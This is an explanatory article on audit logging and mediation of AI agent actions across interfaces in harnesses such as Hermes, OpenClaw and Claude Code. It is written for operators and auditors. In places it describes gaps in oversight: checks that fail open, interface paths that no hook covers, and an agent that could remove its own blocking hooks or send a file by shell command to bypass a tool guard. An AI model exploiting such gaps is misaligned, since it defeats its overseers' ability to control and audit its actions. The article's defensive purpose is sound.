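# Audit logging and mediation of AI agent actions across user interfaces

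## What are audit logging and mediation for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which lets it act outside the conversation, for example by deleting files, sending messages or issuing payments. Audit logging records these actions so that someone who was not there can later establish what the agent did, in what circumstances and with what result. Mediation puts an action through a check that can block it before it takes effect.

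Audit logging and mediation are both much older than language models. Agents complicate them because one agent often works through several interfaces at once (chat apps, terminals, desktop clients, programming interfaces, scheduled jobs), and a log or a check may cover only some of these. The two practices are also easy to confuse because the same piece of code is often meant to do both. A script that receives every tool call can write it to a file, but it can block the call only if it runs before the call does and the surrounding software acts on its output.

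### One turn, step by step

Suppose a user writes to an agent in the company's chat app: "Send the quarterly report to the finance chief." The user expects an email to go out and a short confirmation to appear in the chat. Everything in between is the work of the model and of the harness, which is the software around the model that builds prompts, runs tools and delivers replies. In Hermes, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, it goes roughly like this:

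1. The request arrives. As Nous Research's *Architecture* lays out, an adapter for the chat platform converts the platform's event into a message. The gateway, a long-running process that connects the agent to chat apps, then authorises the user, finds the right session and creates the agent with that session's history.
2. The harness builds the prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request.
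3. The model generates output. This may be a sentence for the user ("I'll look for the report") together with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is a file search.
4. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. Say it finds two files, a draft and a final version.
5. The harness calls the model again, with the search result now in the prompt. The model asks for a lookup in the staff directory and, on the call after that, for the email tool with an address, a subject and an attachment. The harness sends the email.
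6. The model generates text with no tool call in it: "I've sent the quarterly report to the finance chief." That ends the loop. The harness saves the text and hands it back to the adapter, which delivers it to the chat.

The loop in the middle is the same in almost every agent. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes it this way. If the model's output contains tool calls, the agent runs them, appends the results and repeats the loop. If the output is final text, the agent saves and returns it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Anthropic's Claude models, but it defines a "turn" as one round trip inside the loop. Repairing some failing tests therefore takes four turns (run the tests, read the files, edit and re-run, report back), and so does the quarterly report. Hermes counts the whole exchange, from request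 to reply, as one turn. This definition is more useful for an audit because people's complaints are almost always about the whole exchange.

The model generates a request to send the email, and the harness carries it out, so a check can run between the request and its execution. The confirmation in step 6 is only more generated text. It is probably true, but the evidence that the email was sent is the tool's result in step 5. A log that keeps only the agent's replies therefore records what the agent said it did, which is weaker evidence than a record of the actions themselves.

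### What the user sees, and by which route

Many harnesses show output well before step 6. *Streamed output* is text that appears piece by piece while the model is still generating it. *Completed output* is the text that the harness treats as final once the turn has ended. In a chat app, streamed text often appears as a *preview*, a temporary message that the harness later edits, replaces or deletes. According to *Agent loop*, OpenClaw, another open-source agent, collects fragments of text in provisional chat messages during the run, a correction can shorten or clear the current preview, and a separate final message closes the run. Anthropic's SDK sends the fragments to a developer's program only if the developer turns them on, but it always delivers the final text of a successful run in a result message. A program that stores only that result message has no record of the fragments.

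The user of the chat app could have made the same request elsewhere. Hermes has a single agent core, and Nous Research puts the differences between platforms in the entry points. If the user types the request into a terminal, it goes straight into the agent loop, and the harness displays the reply on the screen and saves it to the session database. The request can also run as a scheduled job, for example on the first Monday of each quarter, without a person starting it. The scheduler loads the job, creates a new agent with no conversation history, runs the stored prompt and delivers the response to whichever platform the job specifies. Nobody is watching the output as it is generated or available to answer if it is unclear which of the two files to attach.

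Each of these is an *interface path*, a complete route by which an agent's text or action reaches a user or an outside system. The email has its own path, from the tool to the mail server. So even the simple version of the example has two paths, one for the confirmation and one for the report, and a log of the chat channel covers only the confirmation.

### Hooks, observers and enforcement points

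An operator who wants to log or check any of this usually starts with *hooks*. A hook is a point in the harness where the operator's own code runs when a given event occurs. Hermes offers several dozen, and Nous Research's *Event Hooks* sorts them by what the harness does with the value the code returns. Some hooks replace content and some redirect the flow of the turn. At most hooks, however, the code is an *observer*, which means that it receives a copy of the event and the harness ignores whatever it returns.

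An *enforcement point* is a place where a check can allow, change, hold or refuse an action before it takes effect. In the example, the hook `pre_tool_call` runs just before the email tool. Code in this hook can block the call, so that no email is sent and the model receives the reason as an error message. It can also rewrite the arguments or pass the decision to a human. The hook `post_tool_call` runs after the tool has returned. It has access to the result as well as the arguments, but by then the report has been sent, possibly to the wrong person. OpenClaw has two comparable controls, one that can block a tool call and another that can cancel an outgoing message.

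A hook that runs before an event can't necessarily prevent it. Hermes's `pre_api_request` hook fires immediately before every request to the model provider, but it is only an observer. If an operator's rule there returns "block", the request still goes out.

A check can also crash or time out. It *fails open* if the action then proceeds, and *fails closed* if the harness blocks the action. Hermes does both, depending on the hook. If a Python plugin at `pre_tool_call` raises an error or runs past its time limit (30 seconds by default), the harness blocks the tool. The hook `pre_llm_call`, which can veto an entire turn before the model sees it, fails open: Hermes logs the failure, skips the check and lets the turn continue. If a slow policy server made the check time out, a rule against mailing unpublished accounts would therefore still be enforced at `pre_tool_call` but not at `pre_llm_call`.

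### An audit log is not telemetry

An audit log is a collection of *audit records*, each kept as evidence of one action, its context and its outcome. Its value depends on being complete, unlike the operational telemetry that operators already collect to keep a service running, such as response times, error rates, token counts and traces of individual runs. Telemetry can be sampled because an operator who keeps one turn in a hundred can still estimate the average response time well. But if the finance chief complains about a particular email, there is only a one in a hundred chance that its record was kept.

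How long to keep a log depends on its purpose. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years in storage that nobody can alter. It also lists logging only errors as a common mistake. In the quarterly report example, if the agent attaches the draft instead of the final version, every tool call succeeds and the error log stays empty.

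An audit log built from parts meant for telemetry can be incomplete. For example, Hermes delivers streamed text to observers through a queue of limited size, and if an observer stalls, its queue drops the oldest waiting events. This is a sensible design for a live dashboard, since the alternative is to slow down the agent. But an audit log that relies on this queue may be missing text that the user saw.

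A log can be called an audit log and still leave out the content of an agent's actions. OpenClaw's "audit ledger", by design, holds only metadata about where an event came from and how it ended, without prompts, messages, tool arguments or results. For the quarterly report, it could show that a tool ran and finished, but not which file it attached. There are decent privacy reasons for leaving the content out, and how much of it an audit record needs is a separate question.

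### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that nothing can get round comes from work on operating systems. James Anderson set it out in 1972, in a computer security planning study for the US Air Force, under the name *reference monitor*. This is a component that stands between programs and the things they want to use, and decides on each attempt whether to permit it. Anderson asked for three properties in any mechanism that implements one:

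- It is always invoked. No access happens without it.
- It is tamper-proof. The programs under its control cannot change it or switch it off.
- It is small enough to verify. People can analyse and test it thoroughly enough to trust that it is correct.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the first property into a general design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called it *complete mediation*, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to agents and stress that the system must check every attempt, not just the first. If a user approves one email to the finance chief and the agent then retries with a different attachment, the earlier approval does not cover the retry.

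For an AI agent, complete mediation means checking every action on every path. This is hard to achieve. If an operator guards only the email tool, an agent that also has a terminal tool can email the same file with a one-line command, and the guard never runs. Moving the check to a hook that runs for every tool only partly closes this route, because the check must then recognise when an arbitrary shell command sends an email.

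The other two properties are no easier to achieve. Hermes reads its shell-script hooks, including ones that can block a tool, from a configuration file in the user's own profile directory. An agent whose terminal tool can write to that directory could presumably remove those hooks, unless a sandbox or some other guard prevents it. As for size, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, AgentSandbox, routes data through a firewall and a set of adaptive filters. The firewall applies fixed rules to all traffic between the agent and outside services, and could plausibly meet Anderson's third condition. The filters decide which personal data an agent receives and what it may pass back, and their policies are prompts that the system keeps optimising. They probably could not meet the condition, since nobody knows how to verify exhaustively what a language model will do with a prompt. The filters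 may still be useful as an extra layer, but they are not a reference monitor in the 1972 sense.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works through a case much like the running example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

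The terms accountability, auditability and auditing have distinct meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. *Auditability* is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the activity of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system with poor auditability can still be audited, but the audit tends to be inconclusive.

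Nian and colleagues write the verdict as a tuple, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it occurred, *ν* is the finding ("comply" or "violate") under a stated policy, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. For the quarterly report, *s* would be the email with its recipient and attachment, and *r* might run from the user through the agent to the email tool. The record can also be insufficient to determine *ν*. If the policy allows drafts to leave the finance folder only with approval, and the log has no entries for approvals, an auditor cannot determine whether the email complied, however many other events the log contains.

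Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because they define accountability in terms of what an auditor can determine from the evidence. But auditability doesn't prevent mistakes. A fully auditable agent can still email the wrong file, and the audit will only establish this afterward, so preventing the email requires an enforcement point.

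The two practices depend on each other, though. Nian and colleagues extend their example so that a policy check first blocks a different email, the agent retries with modified content, and a human approves the second version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from a successful evasion of the policy. A blocked email leaves nothing on the mail server, so the evidence has to come from the harness, most directly from the check that blocked it.

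In the quarterly report example, we need to know whether the log, which holds whatever the harness kept at the end, matches the text the user watched appear and change in the chat window. We also need to know whether the code that was probably monitoring the email tool when it ran could have stopped the email.

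## Why can the logged answer differ from what the user saw?

A reply can exist in four versions. *Generated text* is everything the model produces, including sentences it writes between tool calls. *Displayed text* is anything that appeared on the user's screen, even for half a second. *Delivered text* is what the harness sends as its reply and leaves in the channel. *Logged text* is the copy a particular log keeps. These versions are usually identical for a short answer with no tool calls, so a quick test with such an answer tends not to reveal problems in a new log.

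The logged answer can differ from what the user saw because the text keeps changing between the model and the chat window, and each log records it at only one point.

### From the provider's stream to the saved transcript

The model provider sends output as a series of events, each with a small piece of text. According to OpenClaw's *Streaming and chunking*, which postdates release 2026.10.1, OpenClaw merges pieces that arrive in quick succession and refreshes the preview every 75 milliseconds, and each chat channel then applies its own update rate. If the provider pauses, the last few words can stay in the buffer until the next event arrives, so a user who presses stop during the pause may have read less than the model had generated.

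OpenClaw also filters the text. Some models write tool calls as ordinary text, so it withholds anything that might be a tool call until it can tell whether it is one, and hides the calls it recognises. The raw event stream stays append-only, so a log of that stream could contain tool syntax that no user saw.

OpenClaw sends the remaining text to the channel in one of two ways. Block streaming, which is off by default, sends finished chunks as ordinary messages that stay in the chat. Preview streaming repeatedly edits a temporary message. Either way, the stored transcript gets the complete text of the reply.

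Other chat software follows the same pattern. In Cloudflare's *chat agents*, the agent sends each chunk to the client and buffers it in a database. When the stream completes, the agent saves the final message and broadcasts it to everyone connected. In Carbon Design System's *Server communication*, written for developers of chat interfaces, the rule is that the last chunk carries the authoritative state and developers should save that state in the history store. This works well for chat history, since people who reopen a conversation want to read the finished messages. But the history then shows only the final version of a message, and the user may have acted on an earlier one.

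An operator can take a copy at almost any stage. The OpenClaw hooks in the table below come from an older edition of OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*. The hooks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from its *Hooks reference*, which covers releases up to at least 2.1.299. The Hermes hooks come from Nous Research's documentation as of October 2026.

| What the log copies | Where an operator can get it | What the copy leaves out |
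|---|---|---|
| Stream fragments | OpenClaw's raw stream file; Hermes's `on_stream_delta` | Later edits, rewriting and delivery |
| Each response from the model | OpenClaw's `llm_output`; Hermes's `post_api_request` | What reached the screen and, in Hermes, failed attempts |
| The finished answer | Hermes's `post_llm_call`; Claude Code's `Stop` | Interrupted turns, and text from before the last tool call |
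| The outgoing message | OpenClaw's `message_sending` and `message_sent` | Text that the harness never sent |
| The saved transcript | OpenClaw's session transcript; Cloudflare's database | Earlier states of a preview |

The table lists no delivered text for Hermes because Hermes has no hook for it. Nous Research has put off adding one until all its platform adapters can reliably report what they delivered. Hermes passes on message edits from Discord, but it drops the ones its own bot made, which are the preview edits an auditor would want when reconstructing the delivered text.

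### Interim messages and deleted previews

In the quarterly report example, the model writes "I'll look for the report" before it calls the file search. This is an *interim message*, generated in the middle of a turn and not part of the final answer. OpenAI's Responses interface labels such text as commentary, but ordinary Chat Completions and the native interface of Ollama, a program for running models locally, do not.

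Without labels, OpenClaw can't determine whether a sentence is narration or the answer until the turn is over, so it streams all visible text as it arrives. When the turn ends, if block streaming is off, it takes the text after the last tool call as the final reply. It doesn't retract earlier text, so the user has read "I'll look for the report" even though the final reply doesn't contain it. Release 2026.10.1 shipped a field, `textPhaseRequiresTerminal`, for provider plugins that dealt with these phases. OpenClaw now ignores the field, which can't make the harness reclassify text after the fact. Working out what a user saw on a given day may therefore require knowing which build was running.

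Hermes reports interim messages through a separate hook, `on_interim_message`, which includes a flag for whether the text had already streamed. Its finished-answer hook, `post_llm_call`, passes the answer in one field and the full message history in another. An operator who saves only the answer field is probably discarding interim text that Hermes made available.

Previews lose more, because the harness removes them on purpose. OpenClaw's `partial` mode keeps one preview and replaces its contents with the latest text, and on Telegram the final answer then overwrites that same message. In `progress` mode, the default on Discord, Telegram and Slack, the preview shows status lines and narration, and the final answer arrives separately. What becomes of the preview depends on the channel:

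- On Telegram, OpenClaw clears the draft when the turn completes.
- On Discord it deletes the draft once it has delivered the final answer, and tries again if a deletion fails.
- On Slack, where it shows one compact temporary message, it waits until Slack confirms the answer and then deletes the message. In reply threads the default is a card that stays and carries the answer too.
- On Mattermost, whose default is `partial`, the preview normally turns into the answer. If someone has posted below it in the meantime, OpenClaw sends the answer as a new post and deletes the preview.
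- On Matrix it redacts a preview that is already visible when the final message can't reuse it, for example because the final message holds only media.

If a turn on Discord ends in an error, OpenClaw keeps the draft as the record of the failed turn. The intermediate text therefore survives when a tool crashes, but not when the agent emails the wrong file without an error. This makes sense for software that deletes drafts to keep busy channels tidy, but the wrong email is the kind of mistake people complain about.

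A screenshot of a preview would also be an incomplete record. By default, the progress display shows up to eight lines of 120 characters and hides the text of commands, and on Telegram it can combine three consecutive shell calls into one row, "Bash ×3". None of this changes the session history, so it may hold three commands where the user saw one line.

### Superseded answers and retries

In OpenClaw, a plugin can inspect a model's finished answer through a hook called `before_agent_finalize` and ask for one more pass. While that hook is in use, OpenClaw holds assistant replies until the plugin has decided. A later answer replaces any held text from earlier in the turn, even if the later answer is `NO_REPLY`, the token a model outputs to send no reply. The model has then generated a complete answer that nobody received. Replies that were already sent remain in place.

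OpenClaw has a separate rule for attachments. It still delivers media from a superseded answer, but without the old caption. If the agent attaches a chart captioned "Figures from the draft, not yet approved" and then revises its answer, the user could receive the chart without that warning, while a log of model output shows the chart and caption together.

Nous Research's Hermes has a similar gate for turns in which the agent edited code. A plugin at `pre_verify` can send the agent back to work, by default up to three times in a row. Hermes keeps each attempted answer in the history without showing it to the user, so someone reading the log later might think the agent told the user "All tests pass" when the user never saw that sentence.

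In Claude Code, an operator's `Stop` hook can make the model continue, by default for up to eight consecutive rounds. The hook runs only after the model has finished responding. By then the text has normally streamed to the terminal, so the user may read several answers in a row that each looked final.

Retries cause the same problem less visibly. A connection to the provider can break mid-sentence, and the harness then sends the request again. Hermes calls `api_request_error` for each failed attempt and `post_api_request` only for a successful one. If the first attempt broke off after "I've attached the dra" and the second produced "I've attached the final version", a log of successful responses has only the second. A log of stream fragments could have both, but Hermes labels fragments with the turn and the position in the tool loop, not with the attempt number, so an auditor would have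 to use each stream's start and end events to separate the attempts.

### Text rewritten after it was streamed

Operators often want to edit the model's output before anyone reads it, for example to remove an account number. In Hermes, the `transform_llm_output` hook does this. It runs once per turn on the finished answer, and the text it returns replaces the original in both the final display and the stored session. With ordinary streaming, however, the user sees the original text as it arrives, before the hook runs, according to Nous Research's documentation. The same documentation claims that the transcript "never diverges from what the user saw" because the hook changes both copies, but this is true only of the final message.

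The hook can therefore change streamed text, but only after it has appeared. In the desktop app and in chat apps that edit messages in place, the rewritten reply replaces the streamed one when the turn completes. The plain command line can't erase what it has printed, so if the plugin only adds text, Hermes prints the addition below the reply. If the plugin changes the existing text, Hermes prints the whole new version there, labelled as a later transformation.

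Suppose the agent's reply contains the finance chief's private phone number and a plugin removes it. A chat user could have read the number for several seconds, and the stored session gives no sign that it was ever on the screen. A terminal user still has it in the scrollback. (A plugin can ask Hermes to hold the reply back until it has run, at the cost of streaming.)

The order in which plugins run can also cause a mismatch. In OpenClaw, plugins at `message_sending` run one at a time in priority order, and each receives the text as the previous one left it. If a logging plugin runs first, a later plugin may rewrite or cancel the message, but the log entry will still look like a record of what was sent.

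### Display-only rewriting

Claude Code's `MessageDisplay` event lets an operator change the text on the user's screen without changing the record. While an assistant message streams, Claude Code passes each batch of completed lines to the operator's hook and displays the text the hook returns instead. Anthropic suggests using it to strip formatting, adapt text to an application's users, and redact keys or internal hostnames.

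A hook can change the text shown to the user, while the transcript and the model's context keep the original. If a hook turns "the report is on fin-srv-02" into "the report is on [server]", the user reads the second version, the transcript holds the first, and nothing in the model's context shows that they differ. Keeping the original is better for auditing what the model generated, but it makes the transcript the wrong record for auditing what a person read.

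If the hook fails or exceeds its time limit (10 seconds by default), Claude Code shows the original text. In the example in Anthropic's reference, a script failure appears only in the debug output. The transcript is the same whether or not the redaction worked, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the user saw the server's name. An operator could have the hook log its replacements, but the message identifiers it receives don't match those in the transcript, so someone would have to match the two records by time or wording.

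OpenClaw's browser chat shows live events during a run, then replaces them with a history rebuilt from the stored transcript. The rebuilt history omits display directives, tool calls written as text, stray control tokens and entries that consist only of `NO_REPLY`. OpenClaw also shows consecutive identical messages as one bubble with a count. If the user goes back to an earlier message and continues from there, the store keeps the abandoned branch, but OpenClaw shows only the active one.

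A user who reports that text vanished after a page refresh may therefore be right, even though nobody deleted anything. OpenClaw recommends checking the raw transcript file first, then the display filter, then the step that merges live messages with saved ones. An auditor could follow the same order to find out whether the text still exists before investigating why it isn't visible.

### Spoken replies

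Some agents answer with a voice message. The chat then contains only an audio clip, but the harness produced the speech from text. When OpenClaw sends an audio-only reply, the `content` field it passes to message hooks may hold this hidden transcript. A log of outgoing messages will then contain a sentence that the user could hear but not see.

If a plugin rewrites `content` for such a reply, only the transcript that hooks receive changes. For example, if a plugin deletes a customer's name from every outgoing message, the log will omit the name, but the synthetic voice in the recording will presumably still say it.

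### Interrupted turns

The largest gap appears when a turn doesn't finish. Hermes calls `post_llm_call` only if there is a final response and nobody interrupted the turn. If the user presses stop, or the agent reaches its limit on loop iterations without an answer, the hook never runs. Another hook, `on_session_end`, runs at the end of every turn, but Hermes passes it flags for completed, failed and interrupted turns and no message text. An operator who uses both hooks can count the turns that have no logged answer, but can't read them.

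Claude Code behaves much the same. Its `Stop` hook does not run after a user interrupt, and API errors go to a separate event, `StopFailure`. Anthropic warns that even on a normal stop, the transcript file in some versions may not yet contain the final message when the hook runs, and tells developers to read the `last_assistant_message` field instead.

OpenClaw saves more. When a user aborts a run, it writes any buffered partial text to the transcript, with metadata marking it as aborted. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle hooks* describes Think, a framework for chat agents. In Think, the `onChatResponse` hook runs after the harness has saved the assistant message and gives the turn's status as completed, error or aborted. If the turn fails before producing any part of a message, `onChatError` handles it instead. Of these designs, Cloudflare's is the easiest to audit because a cut-off answer arrives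 through the same hook as a complete one and is labelled with its status.

The turn's status is separate from the provider's reason for ending a response. Providers generally report a reason such as a natural end, a tool call, a length limit or a refusal, though the names vary. Hermes forwards a `finish_reason` with each successful request, and Cloudflare attaches a `finishReason` to each step in the tool loop. An auditor also needs the turn's status because the provider treats a response that ends in a tool call as complete, even though the user's answer doesn't exist yet. The provider also has no finish reason to report when the user presses stop.

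The same ending can also look different across harnesses. Claude Code lists `max_output_tokens`, its name for hitting the length limit, among the error types for `StopFailure`. Hermes asks the model to continue from where the limit cut it off, so the reply may be two responses joined together.

Refusals are harder to pick out because a turn in which the model declines in ordinary prose ("I can't send unpublished accounts") can end like any other, with a status of completed. A refusal may also not come from the model. When a Hermes plugin vetoes a turn at `pre_llm_call`, the user sees the plugin's message in place of a reply, and Nous Research's harness stores that message as the assistant's reply, although the model generated none of it. The turn result's exit reason, `blocked_by_plugin_pre_llm_call`, identifies the message as the operator's text, but in a log that keeps only the words, it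 would appear to be the model's.

### The quarterly report, second by second

The harness, timings and wording in this example are invented, but the harness's behavior is based on real harnesses. It shows the latest text in a single preview, roughly as OpenClaw does in `partial` mode, and logs the finished answer from a hook like Hermes's `post_llm_call`. This time the agent picks the wrong file.

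| Second | Generated text | Text on screen | Text delivered | Text logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The user's own request | None | None |
| 2 | "I'll look for the report." (then a file search) | "I'll look for the report." | None | None |
| 5 | "There's a draft and a final version. I'll attach the draft." (then a directory lookup) | "There's a draft and a final version. I'll attach the draft." | None | None |
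| 9 | A call to the email tool, no text for the user | Unchanged | None in the chat; the email leaves with the draft attached | None |
| 11 | "I've sent the quarterly" | "I've sent the quarterly" | None | None |
| 12 | "I've sent the quarterly report to the finance chief." | The same sentence | The same sentence | The same sentence |

At second 12, the chat and the log match word for word, with no mention of a draft in either. But between seconds 5 and 11, the screen showed the one sentence that could have warned the user. A record of tool calls would show which file the agent attached, but not whether the agent had announced its choice, which matters if the question is whether the user had a chance to object.

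Now suppose the user does notice and presses stop. They might be quick, or they might hesitate until the confirmation is half written.

| Stop pressed at | Generated text | Text on screen | Text delivered | Text logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 7 | The two interim messages | "There's a draft and a final version. I'll attach the draft." | None in the chat; no email | None |
| Second 11 | The two interim messages and "I've sent the quarterly" | "I've sent the quarterly" | None in the chat; the email left two seconds earlier | None |

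The log is empty in both cases, although in one of them the agent has already emailed the company's draft accounts to someone. Pressing stop ends text generation but can't recall an email. It also may not immediately end all of the agent's work. OpenClaw tells users not to treat a parent agent's stopped state as confirmation that every subagent has stopped.

After the stop at second 11, a transcript like OpenClaw's could contain "I've sent the quarterly" and a note that the user aborted the run. This would be enough to prompt an auditor to check the mail server. A log of stream fragments would also contain the sentence about the draft, so the auditor could see why the user pressed stop, but it would not prove that the sentence had reached the screen.

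## Which interface paths does a hook or log cover?

A hook can log activity only on the interface paths where the harness loads it. The first sample hook in Nous Research's documentation for Hermes has the description "Log all agent activity to a file". It adds a line to the file when an agent starts on a message, on each round of the tool loop, and when the agent finishes. If the user requests the quarterly report through Telegram, the hook logs the names of the tools, the request and the confirmation, with the request and confirmation each cut to 500 characters. If the user types the same request into a terminal, the hook logs nothing, because it is a *gateway hook* and the terminal client never loads those.

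Anyone who tested this logger only from Telegram would conclude that it works. They would need a list of the agent's other interface paths to find the ones it doesn't cover.

### The paths by which an agent speaks or acts

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists a command line, a full-screen terminal interface (the TUI), a desktop app, a web dashboard, a server for code editors, and messaging platforms including Telegram and email. Other programs can send requests through an API. If the user sends a voice message, the agent receives a transcript from a speech-to-text service.

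Agent turns can also start without a person or a schedule. An earlier version of Hermes started an agent every time the gateway booted, to work through a checklist. Nous Research removed this feature, partly because users didn't know it was running. An inventory based on the list of chat channels would have missed it. Operators can still build the feature themselves, and the published recipe records only the first 200 characters of the agent's answer, in a log line.

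Further paths open up inside a turn:

- A *sub-agent* is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. It makes its own model calls and uses its own tools, and the parent may get back only a summary.
- An *auxiliary model call* is a side request to a model, for example to title a conversation, describe an image or summarise a long history so that it fits into the prompt.
- A *slash command*, such as `/model`, is an instruction to the harness. It can change which model answers without producing any model output.
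- A tool can send a message itself, like the email to the finance chief, or a post to a channel other than the one where the user is waiting.
- A shell command can start a process that keeps working after the turn has ended.
- A reply can cause a network request when a client displays it.

### Coverage in Hermes

Hermes has four hook systems. Gateway hooks are Python handlers that the gateway loads from a directory. Plugin hooks are Python functions that a plugin registers, and they include `pre_tool_call` and most of the other Hermes hooks discussed so far. Shell hooks are scripts that Hermes runs on the same events as plugin hooks. Outbound webhooks send a copy of those events to a web address.

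Nous Research's hook documentation gives no version number, but it mentions a "unified gateway". According to *Release History*, a third-party copy of the release notes, one gateway took over all sessions in v0.23.0. The table below therefore describes v0.23.0 or a later release. The newest build listed in Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) is a v0.23.4 test build dated 25 November 2026.

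| Path | Gateway hooks | Plugin hooks | Shell hooks | Outbound webhooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal (CLI) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TUI and desktop app | No | Yes, but many commands fire no event | Yes, with the same gaps | Not stated |
| Web dashboard | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| API | Not stated | Yes, except the check on incoming messages | Not stated | Not stated |
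| Scheduled jobs | No | Yes | Only with approval in advance | Not stated |
| Sub-agents | No event of their own | Start, end and tool calls | As for plugin hooks | As for plugin hooks |
| Auxiliary model calls | No event | A separate pair of events | As for plugin hooks | As for plugin hooks |
| Slash commands | In messaging apps | Some | Some | Some |
| Voice input | No event for the audio | One event before transcription | As for plugin hooks | As for plugin hooks |
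| Messages sent by a tool | The tool's name | The tool call, but not the delivery | As for plugin hooks | As for plugin hooks |
| Processes started from a shell | The tool's name | The command and the output Hermes captures | As for plugin hooks | As for plugin hooks |

Some of these cells are inferences. For example, Nous Research's summary lists only "CLI + Gateway" for plugin hooks, but individual entries describe how those hooks behave in the desktop app, the API and scheduled jobs. For shell hooks, only one of the documentation's two summary tables includes the desktop app, the TUI and the dashboard, but the detailed text supports including them.

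The name "gateway hook" has become misleading. Since v0.23.0, the gateway has run desktop sessions and scheduled jobs as well as chats, but according to the documentation, neither the desktop app nor scheduled jobs load gateway hooks. The exclusion may be deliberate, or the documentation may be older than the release. Either way, an operator can't tell whether gateway hooks cover a session just by knowing which process runs it.

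A "yes" for plugin hooks also doesn't mean that every hook runs on that interface. With `pre_gateway_dispatch`, a plugin can drop or rewrite an incoming message before the agent receives it. Hermes calls this hook for messages from chat platforms but never for turns from the terminal, the TUI, the desktop app or the API. A plugin that uses it to remove customer numbers from requests would work in Slack but not in a terminal. Conversely, `on_session_open` runs when a local client opens a session but never for a messaging chat.

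Hermes prompts for approval of a shell hook the first time it finds a new combination of event and command, but only in a foreground chat session. The gateway and scheduled jobs skip unapproved hooks and log a warning, unless Hermes is set to accept hooks automatically. An operator could therefore add a script that guards the email tool, see it in the configuration file, and still have the quarterly job run without it.

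### Commands that a client answers itself

A slash command often doesn't need the agent. The client can change a setting or redraw the screen without sending a message to any other process, so a hook in another process isn't triggered.

Hermes has a hook for these commands, `pre_command`, but Nous Research's documentation lists 21 TUI commands that don't fire it, including `/model`, `/undo`, `/retry` and `/rollback`. The desktop app's own menus and pickers don't fire it either, which Nous Research calls a "known gap". Typing `/model` in Telegram fires both `pre_command` and the gateway hook `command:model`, but typing it in the TUI fires neither. Later requests still include the new model's name, so an auditor could work out that the model was switched, but perhaps not who switched it.

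When the classic command line runs a command locally, it notifies the gateway afterwards, so `pre_command` fires after the command has taken effect. If the gateway is older than the client, the hook doesn't fire at all for these commands, and the user gets a single notice saying so.

During a running turn, `/stop`, `/approve` and `/deny` intentionally bypass `pre_command` so that a plugin can't interfere with a user who is trying to stop the agent. Most of these actions still trigger other hooks. `post_approval_response` reports approval decisions, and `agent_loop_stopped` reports interruptions in chat apps, the TUI and the desktop app. `agent_loop_stopped` doesn't fire in the plain command line, where the auditor has to rely on the "interrupted" flag in `on_session_end`.

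### Sub-agents and auxiliary calls

Suppose the agent hands the search for the quarterly report to a sub-agent, which picks the draft. The parent agent then attaches that file, and its log doesn't record that the sub-agent chose between two files.

In both Hermes and Claude Code, tool hooks also run inside sub-agents, so a log of tool calls includes the ones a sub-agent makes, such as a file search. Hermes marks each tool event with a conversation identifier that the sub-agent shares with its parent. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the event includes the sub-agent's own identifier and type. Logging only the end of each sub-agent records much less. In Hermes, `subagent_stop` includes the final summary and a list of tool calls, but with shortened inputs and only the size of each output.

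Hermes calls `subagent_start` only when one agent delegates to another, not when the scheduler or the command line starts an agent, so it can't be used to count all the agents that ran. Group chats with several agents have a separate event, `on_room_member_activity`, because each member works in a hidden session with no client attached. That event covers only local members. If a member runs on another machine, only the plugins on that machine receive its activity.

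Hermes's `pre_api_request` and `post_api_request` hooks cover the main tool loop but omit auxiliary calls by design. This makes debugging easier by keeping titles and summaries out of the trace of a turn. However, an operator who uses these hooks to find out what data went to which provider would miss the summarising call, which can contain the entire conversation. To record it, they need `pre_auxiliary_call` and `post_auxiliary_call`. If the auxiliary call streams its response, `post_auxiliary_call` doesn't include the response text.

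In Hermes's "smart" approval mode, an auxiliary model decides in a side call whether a flagged terminal command may run, without asking the user. `post_approval_response` then identifies the auxiliary model as the decider. A log of the conversation alone would show that the command ran, but not what allowed it.

### The same chat on a different runtime

OpenClaw's coverage depends on which software runs the model loop behind the chat, even if the user stays in the same Telegram chat. OpenClaw can use its own embedded runner or pass the turn to another coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's Copilot. OpenClaw's *Codex harness runtime* explains that when Codex runs the turn, it controls more of the loop, and OpenClaw adapts its plugins to fit.

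OpenClaw's guide to prompt and model hooks gives these differences:

| OpenClaw event | Embedded runner | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_turn_prepare`, which adds context before the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| `model_call_started` and `model_call_ended`, which report each provider call | Yes | No | No |
| `before_agent_finalize`, which can request another pass | Yes | Yes, through a relay | No |

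If an operator counts provider calls with `model_call_ended` and then switches an agent to Codex, the count drops to zero even though the agent is still working, and a dashboard might show the agent as idle.

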